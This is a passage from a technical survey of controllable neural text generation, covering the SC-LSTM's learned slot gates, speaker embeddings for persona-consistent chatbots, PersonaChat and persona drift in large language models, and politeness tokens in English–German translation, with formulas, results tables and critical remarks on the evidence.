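Both entries start near 1, and the network usually begins with the name because people do. Once it writes the placeholder NAME, the first entry drops to near zero and no longer pushes the network to write the name again. The food entry stays near 1 until the network writes the food placeholder. When both entries are near zero, there are no slots left to mention and the sentence can end.

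Because every gate value is below 1, an entry can shrink but never grow. This makes repetition unlikely, but a slot that the gate closes too early cannot reopen. Small reductions also accumulate, so a gate value of 0.98 at each word leaves only 74% of a slot after 15 words. The design also assumes that a sentence expresses each slot exactly once, a limit that Wen (2018) acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Recurrent Neural Network Language Generation for Dialogue Systems*. Later generators used a similar decreasing input to track the remaining length.

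The training data does not label which words express which slot. The network learns this from the cross-entropy loss. An open food slot makes FOOD more probable, which lowers the loss when FOOD is the next word. If the slot stays open after the word has appeared, the network gives too much probability to a second FOOD that the human sentence does not contain. This raises the loss, so training pushes the gate to close. Wen and colleagues plotted the gate values during generation and found that most gates had learned to respond to the right words and phrases, with errors for slots that had few training examples.

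### Penalties for forgotten and bundled slots

Cross-entropy alone did not keep the gates in order, so Wen and colleagues added two terms to the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t) + \lVert d_T\rVert + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta\,\xi^{\lVert d_{t+1}-d_t\rVert}, \qquad \eta = 0.0001,\ \xi = 100$$

The term $\lVert d_T\rVert$ is the length of the act vector at the last word. It is 0 if every slot has closed and 1 if one slot remains fully open. An increase of 1 in this term raises the loss as much as making the whole sentence $e \approx 2.7$ times less probable, so training strongly pushes the network to match every slot to words in each training sentence.

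The last term discourages closing several slots at the same word. With the ordinary Euclidean length, closing one slot changes the vector by 1 and adds a penalty of $0.0001 \times 100^1 = 0.01$, so closing two slots in separate steps adds 0.02. Closing both in one step changes the vector by $\sqrt{2}$ and adds $0.0001 \times 100^{1.414} \approx 0.067$, more than three times as much. This is appropriate because a single word or placeholder normally expresses one slot. The extra 0.047 is still mild, equivalent to a drop of about 5% in the probability of the sentence.

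The formula penalises a slot less for fading gradually than for closing sharply, a side effect that Wen and colleagues do not discuss. A slot that fades by 0.1 at each of ten words adds about 0.0016 to the loss, while one that closes sharply at one of the ten adds 0.011. Only the cross-entropy term therefore trains the model to keep a slot open until it generates the slot's word.

Both penalties are computed during training on sentences that people wrote, never on sentences the network generates. They train the gates to match human sentences to slots. The network could minimize $\lVert d_T\rVert$ by closing every slot at the first word, but it would then lose information that helps predict the placeholders, so cross-entropy counteracts this too.

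### Twenty candidates for each act

Since the network draws words at random, some sentences still go wrong. Wen and colleagues generated 20 candidates for every dialogue act and ranked them by

$$R = -(F_f + F_b + \lambda\,\mathrm{ERR})$$

$F_f$ is the cost of the sentence according to the generator, ERR is the slot error rate, and $\lambda$ is a large constant that ranks sentences with missing or redundant slots last. $F_b$ is the cost according to a second SC-LSTM trained on sentences in reverse order, which helps because some word choices depend on later words that a left-to-right generator has not yet produced. The thesis gives the example of choosing "a" or "an" before "expensive restaurant". A network that works backwards processes "expensive" before the article, so it gives "an" a much higher probability.

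Reranking can make up for a poor generator. If each of a network's 20 candidates independently had a 50% chance of having the right slots, at least five would be correct in 99.4% of cases, and Wen and colleagues scored only the top five. Their published slot error rates therefore reflect both the gate and the reranker, which itself uses slot error to rank candidates.

### Results on restaurants and hotels

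The researchers tested the generator on dialogues about restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. Each subject had eight types of dialogue act and 12 slots. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read real dialogues turn by turn and wrote a suitable reply for each system act, which gave about 5,000 utterances per subject. After delexicalisation, the utterances covered 248 distinct acts for restaurants and 164 for hotels, with about two slots per act. The researchers used three fifths of the utterances for training and averaged the reported scores over five networks with different random starting weights.

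| Generator | Restaurants: slot error | Hotels: slot error | Restaurants: BLEU | Hotels: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 0% | 0% | 0.451 | 0.560 |
| Most similar training example | 0.87% | 1.87% | 0.602 | 0.676 |
| Class-based language models | 8.70% | 5.35% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| LSTM, constant control input | 1.79% | 1.93% | 0.714 | 0.817 |
| LSTM, handwritten switch | 0.63% | 1.53% | 0.717 | 0.818 |
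| SC-LSTM | 0.62% | 0.78% | 0.711 | 0.802 |
| SC-LSTM, two layers | 0.46% | 0.41% | 0.731 | 0.832 |

The two-layer SC-LSTM had the highest BLEU on both subjects and the fewest slot errors of any learned generator. The handwritten rules made no slot errors. Their low BLEU means that their sentences differ from what the online workers wrote, more in style than in accuracy.

The evidence for the learned gate is weaker than the bottom row suggests. On restaurants, the error rates of the handwritten switch and the SC-LSTM of the same depth differ by only 0.01 percentage points, or one slot in 10,000. On hotels, the learned gate halves the error rate, though with slightly lower BLEU. The table has no two-layer LSTM with a constant input or a handwritten switch, so the further improvement in the last row may come from the added layer alone.

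More importantly, the slot error rate leaves out yes/no and "don't care" slots, which were the reason for learning the gate. The published examples show that the SC-LSTM can handle them. For a café that is good for breakfast and closed to children, it wrote five different sentences, all of which said that children were not allowed. For a caller who wanted a hotel and had no preference about dogs, it wrote "there are 182 hotels if you do not care whether dogs are allowed". But the researchers did not report how often it got such slots right.

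Only the human ratings cover every kind of slot. Judges compared outputs for 1,000 new restaurant acts and scored each sentence from 1 to 3 on information (whether it contained everything requested) and naturalness (whether a person could have written it). On information, the SC-LSTM scored 2.59, its two-layer version 2.58, and a plain recurrent network with the handwritten switch 2.53, a difference that could be due to chance. On naturalness, the two-layer version scored 2.51 and the plain network 2.42, and judges preferred the two-layer version in 64% of direct comparisons. The plain network lacked the LSTM's better memory and the extra layer, so the preference reflects those differences as well as the gate.

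### Harder data and outside tests

The restaurant data has about 20 human sentences for each distinct act, so most test acts also occur in training. Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017) showed in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* that this makes the task easy. A program that picked a random training sentence with the same act and slots reached a BLEU of 0.72. An ordinary LSTM that received the act at every step reached 0.932, and the same network with SC-LSTM units reached 0.931. On a second dataset, whose system replies originally came from templates, the ordinary LSTM scored 0.851 and the SC-LSTM version 0.812. All the networks used reranking on slot errors. The researchers suggest that the gated network overfitted these small datasets because it has more weights. They did not publish slot error rates, so their result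 shows that the gate does little for wording on such data, but not how many omissions it prevents.

Wen's thesis includes a broader comparison. It adds two subjects, laptops and televisions, for which the researchers listed every possible combination of act type and slots and collected one sentence for each. The result was about 13,000 distinct acts for laptops and 7,000 for televisions, so a network has to combine phrases it has learned separately. The thesis also tests an encoder-decoder with attention, a mechanism that computes a fresh set of weights over the slots at every word and feeds their weighted average to the network. These are the slot error rates:

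| Generator | Restaurants | Hotels | Laptops | Televisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, handwritten switch | 0.74% | 2.67% | 1.10% | 2.50% |
| SC-LSTM | 0.38% | 3.07% | 0.79% | 2.31% |
| Encoder-decoder with attention | 2.78% | 4.69% | 4.04% | 3.18% |

The learned gate beat the handwritten switch on three subjects but lost on hotels, where it had done clearly better in 2015. Differences of this size evidently depend on details of training and generation. Attention did worse than either gate on all four subjects, though BLEU hardly varied among the three methods. Wen's explanation is that attention can return to a slot the sentence has already expressed, while a gate turns the slot off permanently.

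Human judges rated all three networks' restaurant sentences about as informative and natural as sentences people had written. For laptops, they gave the SC-LSTM 4.00 out of 5 for informativeness, below the handwritten rules (4.14) and the human sentences (4.28). Yet in direct comparisons they preferred the SC-LSTM to the rules 76.5% of the time, presumably because it sounded more natural. They had no clear preference between the learned gate and the handwritten switch. Wen suspects that the laptop data, which had one sentence per act, were too sparse to train the gates properly.

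*Variational Cross-domain Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) describes a successor to the SC-LSTM that draws a random vector before it writes each sentence. When trained on all four subjects together, it outperformed the SC-LSTM on every measure and reduced slot errors most on the harder subjects, laptops and televisions.

### Moving to a new subject with little data

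Collecting thousands of sentences for each new subject is expensive, so one alternative is to train a generator on a subject with plenty of data and then continue training it on a few sentences about the new one (fine-tuning). Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2016) point out in *Multi-domain Neural Network Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that this helps only in part. Grammar and common phrases carry over from laptops to televisions, but the ability to describe screen size does not, because no laptop sentence in their data switched on the control vector's entry for screen size. The weights connecting that entry to the network are still untrained, so the network must learn to describe screen size from the few new sentences alone.

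They addressed this by counterfeiting television data from laptop data. They first sorted the slots of both subjects into three classes: properties that a user can search by, properties that a user can ask about, and yes/no properties. Then, in each delexicalised laptop sentence, they replaced every slot that televisions lack with a random television slot from the same class. For example, "Zeus 19 is a heavy laptop with a 500GB memory" provides the pattern for a sentence about a television of a certain product family with a 29-inch screen. They made the same replacements in the dialogue act so that the control input still matched the text. Training on these pairs exercises every entry of the new control vector and trains the gates to close each slot at the matching placeholder, before the network is given any real sentences about televisions.

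Random replacement also produces nonsense, since a phrase that suits weight may not suit a product family. The researchers therefore continued training on the real sentences they had. When real data were scarce, counterfeiting gave higher BLEU and lower slot error than fine-tuning or training from scratch, both in transfers from laptops to televisions and in transfers from restaurants and hotels to laptops and televisions. The thesis extended the comparison to six transfers among the four subjects, with the same outcome.

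A last stage, discriminative training, changes what the network optimises. For each dialogue act $d$, the network generates 50 candidate sentences, and a program removes duplicates and gives each remaining candidate $y$ a score $S(y)$: its BLEU against the human sentence minus its slot error rate. Training then raises the expected score

$$\sum_{y} q(y)\,S(y), \qquad q(y) = \frac{p(y \mid d)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid d)^{\gamma}}$$

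With $\gamma = 5$, the weights $q$ emphasise the network's most probable candidates. Suppose two candidates both have a BLEU of 0.6, but one omits one of two slots and so scores 0.1, while the other is complete and scores 0.6. If the faulty candidate is $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times as probable as the complete one, its weight is 0.73 and the expected score is 0.23. Training can raise the expected score by moving probability to the complete sentence. The loss therefore includes a direct measure of whether generated text follows the control input, whereas cross-entropy rewards only predicting human sentences, and the SC-LSTM's penalties reward only closing its gates over the course of a sentence.

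Discriminative training lowered slot error more than it raised BLEU. The researchers suggest this is because BLEU for a single sentence only approximates the score for a whole test set. Human judges then rated four versions of the generator on televisions, using the same scale from 1 to 3. A network trained from scratch on about 700 sentences, a tenth of the real data, scored 2.00 for information. Adapting a network trained on laptop data with the same 700 sentences raised this to 2.45, and discriminative training raised it to 2.51. A network trained on all the television data scored 2.54, which was not reliably different from 2.51. The adapted network still sounded less natural than the fully trained one (2.19 against 2.36).

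Judges preferred the network with discriminative training to the one trained from scratch on the same small sample 86% of the time, but preferred it to the fully trained network only 42% of the time. Most of the benefit came before the discriminative stage, since judges preferred the network with that stage to the adapted network without it only 52% of the time. Adaptation helped less in the other direction, from televisions to laptops. The judges did not compare counterfeiting with plain fine-tuning, so the evidence that counterfeiting is better comes only from the automatic scores.

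Wen et al. used discriminative training only where data were scarce. When there were plenty of sentences about a subject, it favoured high-scoring outputs so strongly that the generator could no longer vary its wording. Avoiding the repetitiveness of handwritten templates had been one of the main reasons to learn a generator from data.

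## 2016: Controlling persona with speaker embeddings (Li et al.)

A restaurant system looks up what it has to say in a database, but a small-talk program has no such record of its own age or home town. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) asked an encoder-decoder trained on 25 million Twitter exchanges some everyday questions. Its answer to "Where do you live now?" was "I live in Los Angeles", but its answer to a question about the city was "I live in Madrid", and to one about the country, "England, you?" It gave its age first as 16 and then as 18.

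The network was trained on replies by tens of thousands of people, with no input identifying who was replying, so it learned a mixture of everyone's answers to each question. Picking the most probable reply then gives what Li and colleagues call a consensus response. The most common answer to one wording of "Where do you live?" may come from Californians and the most common answer to another from Spaniards. The training loss has no term that compares the two answers, so they can contradict each other even though each is reasonable on its own.

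### One vector per speaker

Their remedy, the Speaker Model, learns a speaker embedding $v_i$ for each person $i$ in the training data. The encoder reads the incoming message as before. The decoder receives $v_i$ at every word of the reply, together with the previous hidden state and the embedding of the latest word. The forget gate, for example, becomes

$$f_t = \sigma\big(W_f\,[h_{t-1};\, x_t;\, v_i]\big)$$

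The other two gates and the candidate content use the same three inputs but have their own weights. Since $v_i$ stays constant throughout a reply, it acts as a set of biases specific to the speaker, much like the reviewer's identity in the beer-review network of Lipton and colleagues.

The embeddings start as random numbers. When the network mispredicts a word in one of speaker $i$'s replies, training adjusts $v_i$ and the shared weights. Other speakers' replies don't change $v_i$. Nobody labels a speaker's age, country or sex, so $v_i$ comes to reflect such traits only as far as they help predict that speaker's words.

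Speakers who write alike end up with similar vectors, so the network can answer questions for a speaker who never answered them in the training data. Suppose two speakers both sound British, but only the first has written "I live in the UK". Training moves their vectors in similar directions because they use many of the same words. Learning to predict "UK" for the first speaker also changes the shared weights that turn a vector into biases. The second speaker's similar vector then produces nearly the same biases, so the network becomes more likely to write "UK" for both. This is an educated guess based on resemblance, so if the second speaker is a Briton living in Madrid, the network will probably still place them in the UK unless something in their tweets suggests Spain.

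People also adjust how they talk to the person in front of them. In the television comedy *Friends*, Ross talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. The Speaker-Addressee Model therefore replaces $v_i$ with a vector for the pair:

$$V_{ij} = \tanh(W_1 v_i + W_2 v_j)$$

$i$ is the speaker and $j$ is the addressee. The two matrices differ, so Ross talking to Rachel gets a different vector from Rachel talking to Ross. Thirteen characters form 156 ordered pairs, but the model learns only 13 vectors and two matrices. It can also compute a $V_{ij}$ for two characters who never share a scene. Without the tanh, the pair vector would be a sum, and a given addressee would shift it by the same amount for every speaker.

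### Choosing among many replies

Encoder-decoders for conversation have a second weakness, a preference for replies such as "I don't know" that fit almost any message. Li and colleagues dealt with it by reranking. The decoder builds up its replies with a beam search, which keeps the 200 most probable unfinished replies at every step and adds each finished one to a list. A separate formula then scores the list:

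$$\log p(R \mid M, v) + \lambda \log p(M \mid R) + \gamma\,|R|$$

The first term is the decoder's score for reply $R$ to message $M$ by the speaker with vector $v$. The second comes from a network trained to predict the message from the reply. The third depends on the reply's length $|R|$. Li et al. chose the weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to maximise BLEU on development data.

The middle term penalises dull replies because they reveal little about the message. In an example with invented scores, the question is "What did you have for dinner?" and the decoder gives "I don't know" a log probability of −4 and "Chicken and rice" one of −7, so the decoder alone ranks "I don't know" higher. But "I don't know" could answer thousands of questions, so the reverse network gives this question a log probability of only −15 from that reply, against −9 from "Chicken and rice". With $\lambda = 1$ and no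 length term, the totals are −19 and −16, and the specific reply wins. Yu and colleagues' noisy-channel method also relies on recovering the input from the output. The reverse network does not receive the speaker's vector, so this term favours replies that suit the message, whether or not they suit the speaker.

### Prediction improves a little

The main training data came from 74,003 Twitter users who had each taken part in at least 60 exchanges in the first half of 2012. Training a four-layer LSTM took about a month on one GPU. The Twitter data had labels only for the person replying, so for the Speaker-Addressee Model the researchers used scripts of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with 13 main characters and 69,565 turns. The scripts had too little text to learn conversation from, so the researchers first trained a network on more than 60 million lines of film subtitles and then continued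 training it on the scripts.

The table gives BLEU in percent, so 0.92 here would be 0.0092 on the scale of the earlier sections.

| Data and measure | No speaker vector | Speaker Model | Speaker-Addressee Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | not tested |
| Twitter, BLEU | 0.92 | 1.12 | not tested |
| Twitter, BLEU with reranking | 1.41 | 1.66 | not tested |
| Television, perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
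| Television, BLEU | 1.60 | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Television, BLEU with reranking | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.88 |

Conditioning on the speaker reduced cross-entropy on Twitter by about 0.16 bits per word. The BLEU scores are very low because a tweet has many good replies and the test compares each output with just one of them. On another Twitter test set, with up to ten reference replies per message, the network without speaker vectors scored 5.82 and real human replies scored 6.08 (against one reference fewer). People converse much better than the network did, yet their score was only slightly higher, so a gain of a few tenths in BLEU is weak evidence of better conversation.

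On Twitter, reranking raised BLEU by 0.49, more than the speaker vector did. The vector added 0.20 without reranking and 0.25 with it, which does not really support Li and colleagues' argument that the vector matters less once reranking has removed the dull replies. Conditioning on the addressee as well as the speaker made no significant difference, and the researchers suspect that the scripts were too short for the network to learn how particular pairs talk.

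The sample replies are more informative. When the model answered a question about home towns as ten randomly chosen users, its answers included England, Manchester, Liverpool, Texas and LA. The user from Texas had Mexican food for dinner, and three users had "spag bol". Some replies were useless, such as "My hometown." On the television data, the model often addressed the right person, as when Rachel's reply to Ross's "Do you love me?" ended with "(kisses him)". But the speaker affected the replies less. Sheldon and Penny both told Emily "Of course, I love you, Emily", although Sheldon is famously awkward about affection.

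### Testing for contradictions

Li and colleagues also tested for contradictions, the problem that motivated the work, because perplexity and BLEU do not measure them. They wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?" They generated answers to each pair for 20 random speakers, making 480 pairs of answers, and had the network without speaker vectors answer the same questions. Five judges saw both networks' answers side by side and rated which network was more consistent.

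After the researchers averaged the ratings and dropped the ties, the Speaker Model won 56.7% of cases. The judges clearly preferred it in 6.1% of cases and the other network in 1.6%. The speaker vector helped, but in most comparisons the judges saw little difference. One reason is that a consensus answer is often safe. "I'm not pregnant" suits most people who might face the question, so a network that always gives it will rarely contradict itself. The judges also could not know whether an answer was true of the real Twitter user, so the test measured consistency but not accuracy.

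In two published examples, the speaker vector works for one user and fails for another. The second column lists answers from the network without speaker vectors.

| Question | No speaker vector | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are you from? | England | England | England |
| In which city do you live now? | Madrid | London | Jakarta |
| In which country do you live now? | England | England | Indonesia |
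| What is your major? | Psychology | Business | Business |
| What did you study in college? | English literature | Business studies | Psychology |

The second user's vector evidently carries some information about Indonesia, since with it the network names both Jakarta and the right country for it. Yet the reply to "Where are you from?" is "England, you?", exactly what the network wrote without speaker vectors. The vector probably shifts probabilities without fixing any fact. Suppose the network's general preference makes "England" eight times as probable as "Indonesia" for this wording and twice as probable for another, and the vector multiplies the odds of "Indonesia" by four. Then "Indonesia" becomes the more probable answer for the second wording but not for the first. Li and colleagues similarly describe their model as a trade-off between a model of one person and a model of conversation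 in general.

### People who have no vector

The work's stated goal was to converse as any person would, given their profile, even if that person was not known in advance. A table of speaker embeddings cannot do this because it has no vector for a new speaker. Nobody can write one by hand either, because the numbers in a vector have no individual meaning. A company that wants a polite 40-year-old support agent has to find a similar speaker in the data and use that speaker's vector.

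Most people missing from a conversation dataset have still written other text. In *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, Luan, Brockett and colleagues (2017) used such text to learn a vector for each person. They trained a conversation network on about 4 million exchanges by 7,000 Twitter users. For each of 20 other users, they collected at least 9,000 posts that were not part of any conversation. Because these posts did not answer a message, the researchers trained a second encoder to read each post and the decoder, which both tasks shared, to reproduce it. Training alternated between this copying task and ordinary conversation. Each new user's vector started with random values, which the copying task adjusted.

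On held-out conversations of the 20 users, perplexity fell from 61.17 to 43.21 and BLEU rose from 1.31 to 2.25. Judges who had seen five tweets by a user also matched the new network's replies to that user more often than the old network's. The gains were largest for users with a distinctive role or manner, such as a technical support worker and a user fond of exclamation marks, and smaller for those who tweeted about daily life.

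It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the speaker vector, because the network used for comparison was not trained on the 20 users' writing. Luan and colleagues also trained a separate network for each user, without a speaker vector. These networks had an even lower perplexity (39.83), though their BLEU was only 1.69. The vector's clearest advantage is that one network can serve all 20 people.

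Wang, Jojic and colleagues (2017), in *Steering Output Style and Topic in Neural Response Generation*, needed far less text than nine thousand posts and did not use speaker identities. They began with a general network trained on 46 million message-reply pairs from Twitter and gave it a persona from a small text sample, such as 495 sentences of *Star Wars* dialogue or 6,474 sentences from John F. Kennedy's speeches. Sentences from a speech are not replies to chat messages, so a reverse network generated a message that each sentence could answer. They then continued training the general network on these pairs and stopped before it overfitted.

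Judges read replies to 64 questions that might come up in a political debate and marked those that seemed to come from the persona. They recognised *Star Wars* in 27% of the adapted network's replies and 3% of the general network's. The figures were 21% and 10% for Kennedy, and 31% and 23% for a group of songwriters. These networks also received a topic hint with each question. Another version of the system retrieved real Kennedy sentences as replies, and judges recognised only 22% of them, so the adapted network's replies were about as recognisable as Kennedy's own sentences.

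This method stores the persona in the network's weights, so each new persona requires training a separate copy of the network. Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying the general network's word probabilities by those of a language model of Kennedy's speeches, which leaves the general network unchanged. Judges recognised Kennedy in only 13.5% of the resulting replies.

### Written profiles

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) preferred explicit written profiles to hard-to-interpret vectors because anyone can write a profile. They paid online workers to write 1,155 short profiles of at least five sentences each, with sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Other workers then each took on a random profile and got to know one another in pairs. The resulting dataset, PersonaChat, contains 10,907 dialogues, and later tests of controllable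 chatbots also used it.

People tend to repeat the words of a profile, and a network could do well just by copying them. Another group of workers therefore reworded every profile so that it shared no important words with the original. For example, "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan".

The researchers tried two ways of giving the profile to a recurrent encoder-decoder. The simpler one places the profile in front of the dialogue, and the encoder reads both. The other stores each profile line as a vector of its own and applies attention to these vectors at every word:

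$$a_t = \mathrm{softmax}(F\,W_a h_t), \qquad c_t = a_t^{\top} F$$

The rows of $F$ are the profile lines, $a_t$ holds their weights given the decoder's current state $h_t$, and the average $c_t$ goes into the decoder with the next word. A question about pets can thus bring up the line about a dog while the line about a new job stays in the background. The two methods gave very different perplexities:

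| Method | No profile | Original profile | Reworded profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in front of the dialogue | 38.08 | 40.53 | 40.65 |
| Attention to separate profile lines | 38.08 | 34.54 | 38.21 |

Putting the profile before the conversation made predictions worse than leaving it out, probably because the encoder had to compress both into a single final state. Attention avoided this problem but lost its whole advantage when the profiles were reworded. The network had mainly learned to reuse the profile's words. Connecting basketball with Michael Jordan would have required world knowledge that 10,907 dialogues could not supply.

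Workers then chatted with the networks, without knowing that their partners were programs, and had to pick the partner's profile from two. They were right 72% of the time when the network used attention to the profile and 51% when it had no profile, so the profile clearly showed in the conversation. Consistency ratings rose only from 2.98 to 3.14 out of 5, which could easily be chance with 100 dialogues per network. Engagement ratings hardly changed, going from 3.18 to 3.13. In a second system, which picked its replies from existing ones, the profile lowered engagement from 3.88 to 3.50. Human partners scored 4.36 for consistency and 4.25 for engagement.

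### Past conversations as the input

A list of hobbies also leaves out most of what makes a person's writing recognisable, such as tone, grammar and slang. *Large Scale Multi-Actor Generative Dialog Modeling* (Boyd, Puri et al., 2020) found that networks given written profiles kept to the facts but all sounded like the same average person. The paper's network was instead given up to eight of the person's earlier Reddit comments, along with the comments they had replied to. It could then imitate a speaker absent from its training data without learning a new vector or changing its weights.

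Their network had the same design as GPT-2, a transformer language model from OpenAI. They took versions already trained on large, varied collections of text and trained them further on 10.3 million Reddit conversations. They also compared three ways of supplying the old comments, each in a network trained from scratch. Placing the comments before the conversation, so that a single transformer read everything, gave the best perplexity, 19.10. A separate encoder for the comments gave 22.09 in a network of about the same size, and compressing them into a single vector gave 22.43. Even with twice as many weights, the vector version reached only 20.49.

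Placing the profile in front of the conversation had failed in PersonaChat because a recurrent encoder has to compress the text. It works with a transformer, which can attend directly to every earlier word at each step, so the whole profile stays available. The change of architecture therefore removed the main technical argument for a separate persona input.

The old comments helped only modestly. They lowered perplexity from 19.39 to 18.92 in a network with 355 million weights, while enlarging the network from 117 million weights to 8.3 billion lowered it from 23.14 to about 13. When human judges chose which of two replies better matched the person's old comments, they preferred the network with access to those comments in 41% of cases and the one without in 39%. The benefit was clearer in long conversations, where the network without the comments drifted towards the style of the conversation.

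The largest network did better on this question than the users' real replies (42% against 38%). This result may be less impressive than it sounds, because the judges saw each user's eight most popular comments, and people do not always write the way they do in their most popular comments. A network that echoes those comments can therefore seem more like the user than a real reply does.

*Dialogue History Matters!* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also suggests that a learned vector adds little once the network has people's earlier messages. The paper studies response selection, where a program picks a reply from a list of candidates. On technical support chats, giving the network up to 100 earlier messages by the person replying raised the share of correct choices among ten candidates from 68.7% to 78.2%. When a learned embedding for the other person in the conversation was added, the share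 fell to 77.8% at best. On the Chinese social network Weibo, adding the embedding raised the share from 74.5% to 74.6%. These results don't settle how useful the Speaker Model is, because the embedding represented the addressee and the network already had the speaker's own messages. Some users also appeared only a handful of times, while every speaker in the 2016 study had at least 60 exchanges.

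Learned vectors are still used where readability matters less, such as in recommendation systems. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai et al., 2026) describes them as the dominant choice there because they are efficient and rank products well. However, nobody can tell what such a vector encodes about a customer. Written profiles are readable, but there is no single correct profile to train on. Tan and colleagues combine the two by having a language model write a customer's profile and rewarding it when the profile's embedding is close to that of the next product the customer chose.

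Large language models can also take a user vector directly. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems in which an encoder turns a person's data into a soft prompt, a set of vectors that the model receives in place of ordinary words. Because the encoder computes these vectors from the data, a new user no longer needs a row in an embedding table. As with the 2016 speaker embeddings, people can't interpret the numbers in these vectors.

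### Persona consistency in large language models

Most chatbots now receive their persona as written instructions at the start of the conversation. The models behind them have the world knowledge that the PersonaChat networks lacked, but researchers still test them with repeated questions, as Li and colleagues did. In *PICon* (2026), one program interrogates another that plays a persona. The interrogator asks basic questions, follows up on the answers, searches the web to check claims such as a university course code, and then asks the basic questions again. In the paper's example, the persona gives its year of birth as 1967 the first time and 1983 the second.

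Another problem in long conversations is persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like its assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which the open model LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Newer models also drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations ran for 28 turns. After every four turns, four language models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, giving a total from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

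The Speaker Model adds the speaker embedding at every word, so a longer conversation doesn't dilute it, although the general model can still outweigh it. Instructions given at the start are diluted as the transcript grows, so repeating them should help, and it did to some extent. Inserting the full description again at intervals slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%. Giving the reminders on a fixed schedule or only after the score had dropped made no consistent difference.

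In the most effective method, another language model compared each symptom's current rating with its starting rating and gave the model a few sentences of feedback on what to correct. This slowed the decline by 87%, though the average score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. A constant reminder has the same limitation as the constant dialogue act that Wen and colleagues set out to replace, because it contains no record of what the text has already expressed.

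A falling score in this experiment means that fewer symptoms were visible in the latest four turns, not necessarily that the student contradicted anything. A real student might also talk less about losing focus as a chat moves on. The subject of the conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models stayed close to their default assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy or turned to the nature of AI.

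Training a model on a person's own words, as researchers did in 2016 and 2017, still seems to produce a steadier persona than describing the person in a prompt. *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic meetings, measured how accurately the speaker could be identified from each turn, early and late in a simulation. With prompts alone, this accuracy changed by 0.128 on average. With models fine-tuned on real speakers' contributions, it changed by 0.080, and these models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons.

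## 2016: Controlling politeness and length

Politeness is a narrower property than a persona, and in German it is part of the grammar. Speakers must address a listener as either the familiar *du* or the polite *Sie*, and the verb changes to match. English has only "you", so a program that translates English film subtitles into German must choose between the two forms, often without enough information in the source sentence. Even when the source language makes the same distinction, copying its choice is unreliable because conventions differ. Swedish speakers, for example, use the familiar form more widely than French speakers do.

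Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, let the user choose between polite and informal German. They added a special token for the chosen style, called a side constraint, to the end of the English sentence. Their translation model was a recurrent encoder-decoder with attention. The encoder computes a vector for the token as it does for any word, and the decoder can attend to that vector when generating a pronoun or verb, so its hidden state does not have to preserve the politeness signal.

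### Labelling subtitles by rule

The training data, 5.58 million pairs of English and German subtitles, had no politeness labels, so a program added them by analysing the grammar of each German sentence. It labelled a sentence informal if it contained a familiar pronoun or an imperative verb, and polite if it contained a polite pronoun. Capital letters usually distinguish *Sie* ("you") from *sie* ("they"), but not at the start of a sentence, where the program also checked that the English contained "you" or "your". Sentences that matched both labels counted as informal because this rule for *Sie* was the least reliable. The program found 1.09 million informal and 0.48 million polite sentences, and treated the remaining 4 million as neutral.

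If every labelled sentence carried a token and no neutral sentence did, the network would never see an address pronoun without a token, so it would learn to avoid such pronouns whenever the user gave no token. It would also learn that a token always comes with an address pronoun, so a user who requested polite German for a whole film would get *Sie* in sentences that address nobody.

Sennrich and colleagues therefore added a politeness token to only half of the labelled sentences, so that the network also learned to translate without one. They also added a randomly chosen token to half of the neutral sentences, so that the network learned to ignore the token where politeness was irrelevant. They redrew the tokens for each pass through the data.

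Sentences with a politeness label and neutral sentences have to be marked at the same rate, so that the presence of a token doesn't predict whether an address pronoun will follow. About 28% of all sentences had a politeness label, so at equal rates about 28% of both the marked and the unmarked sentences address someone. If the neutral sentences had stayed unmarked, 100% of the marked sentences and 16% of the unmarked ones would have addressed someone.

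### Two thousand sentences with "you"

The main test used 2,000 subtitle sentences whose English contained "you" or a related form. The same trained network translated them with no token, with the polite token on every sentence, with the informal token on every sentence, and with the token that matched the human reference translation. The table shows the number of German outputs with each label and the BLEU score in percent.

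| Token | Neutral | Polite | Informal | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 351 | 1,471 | 20.7 |
| Polite | 208 | 1,728 | 64 | 17.9 |
| Informal | 141 | 28 | 1,831 | 20.2 |
| Matching the reference | 161 | 567 | 1,272 | 23.9 |
| (Human reference) | 429 | 524 | 1,047 | |

The polite token raised the number of polite outputs from 351 to 1,728. Most outputs were already informal, but the informal token still raised their number from 1,471 to 1,831. No German speakers rated how polite the translations sounded. The program that had labelled the training data also labelled these outputs, so the counts measure how well the network learned the program's rules.

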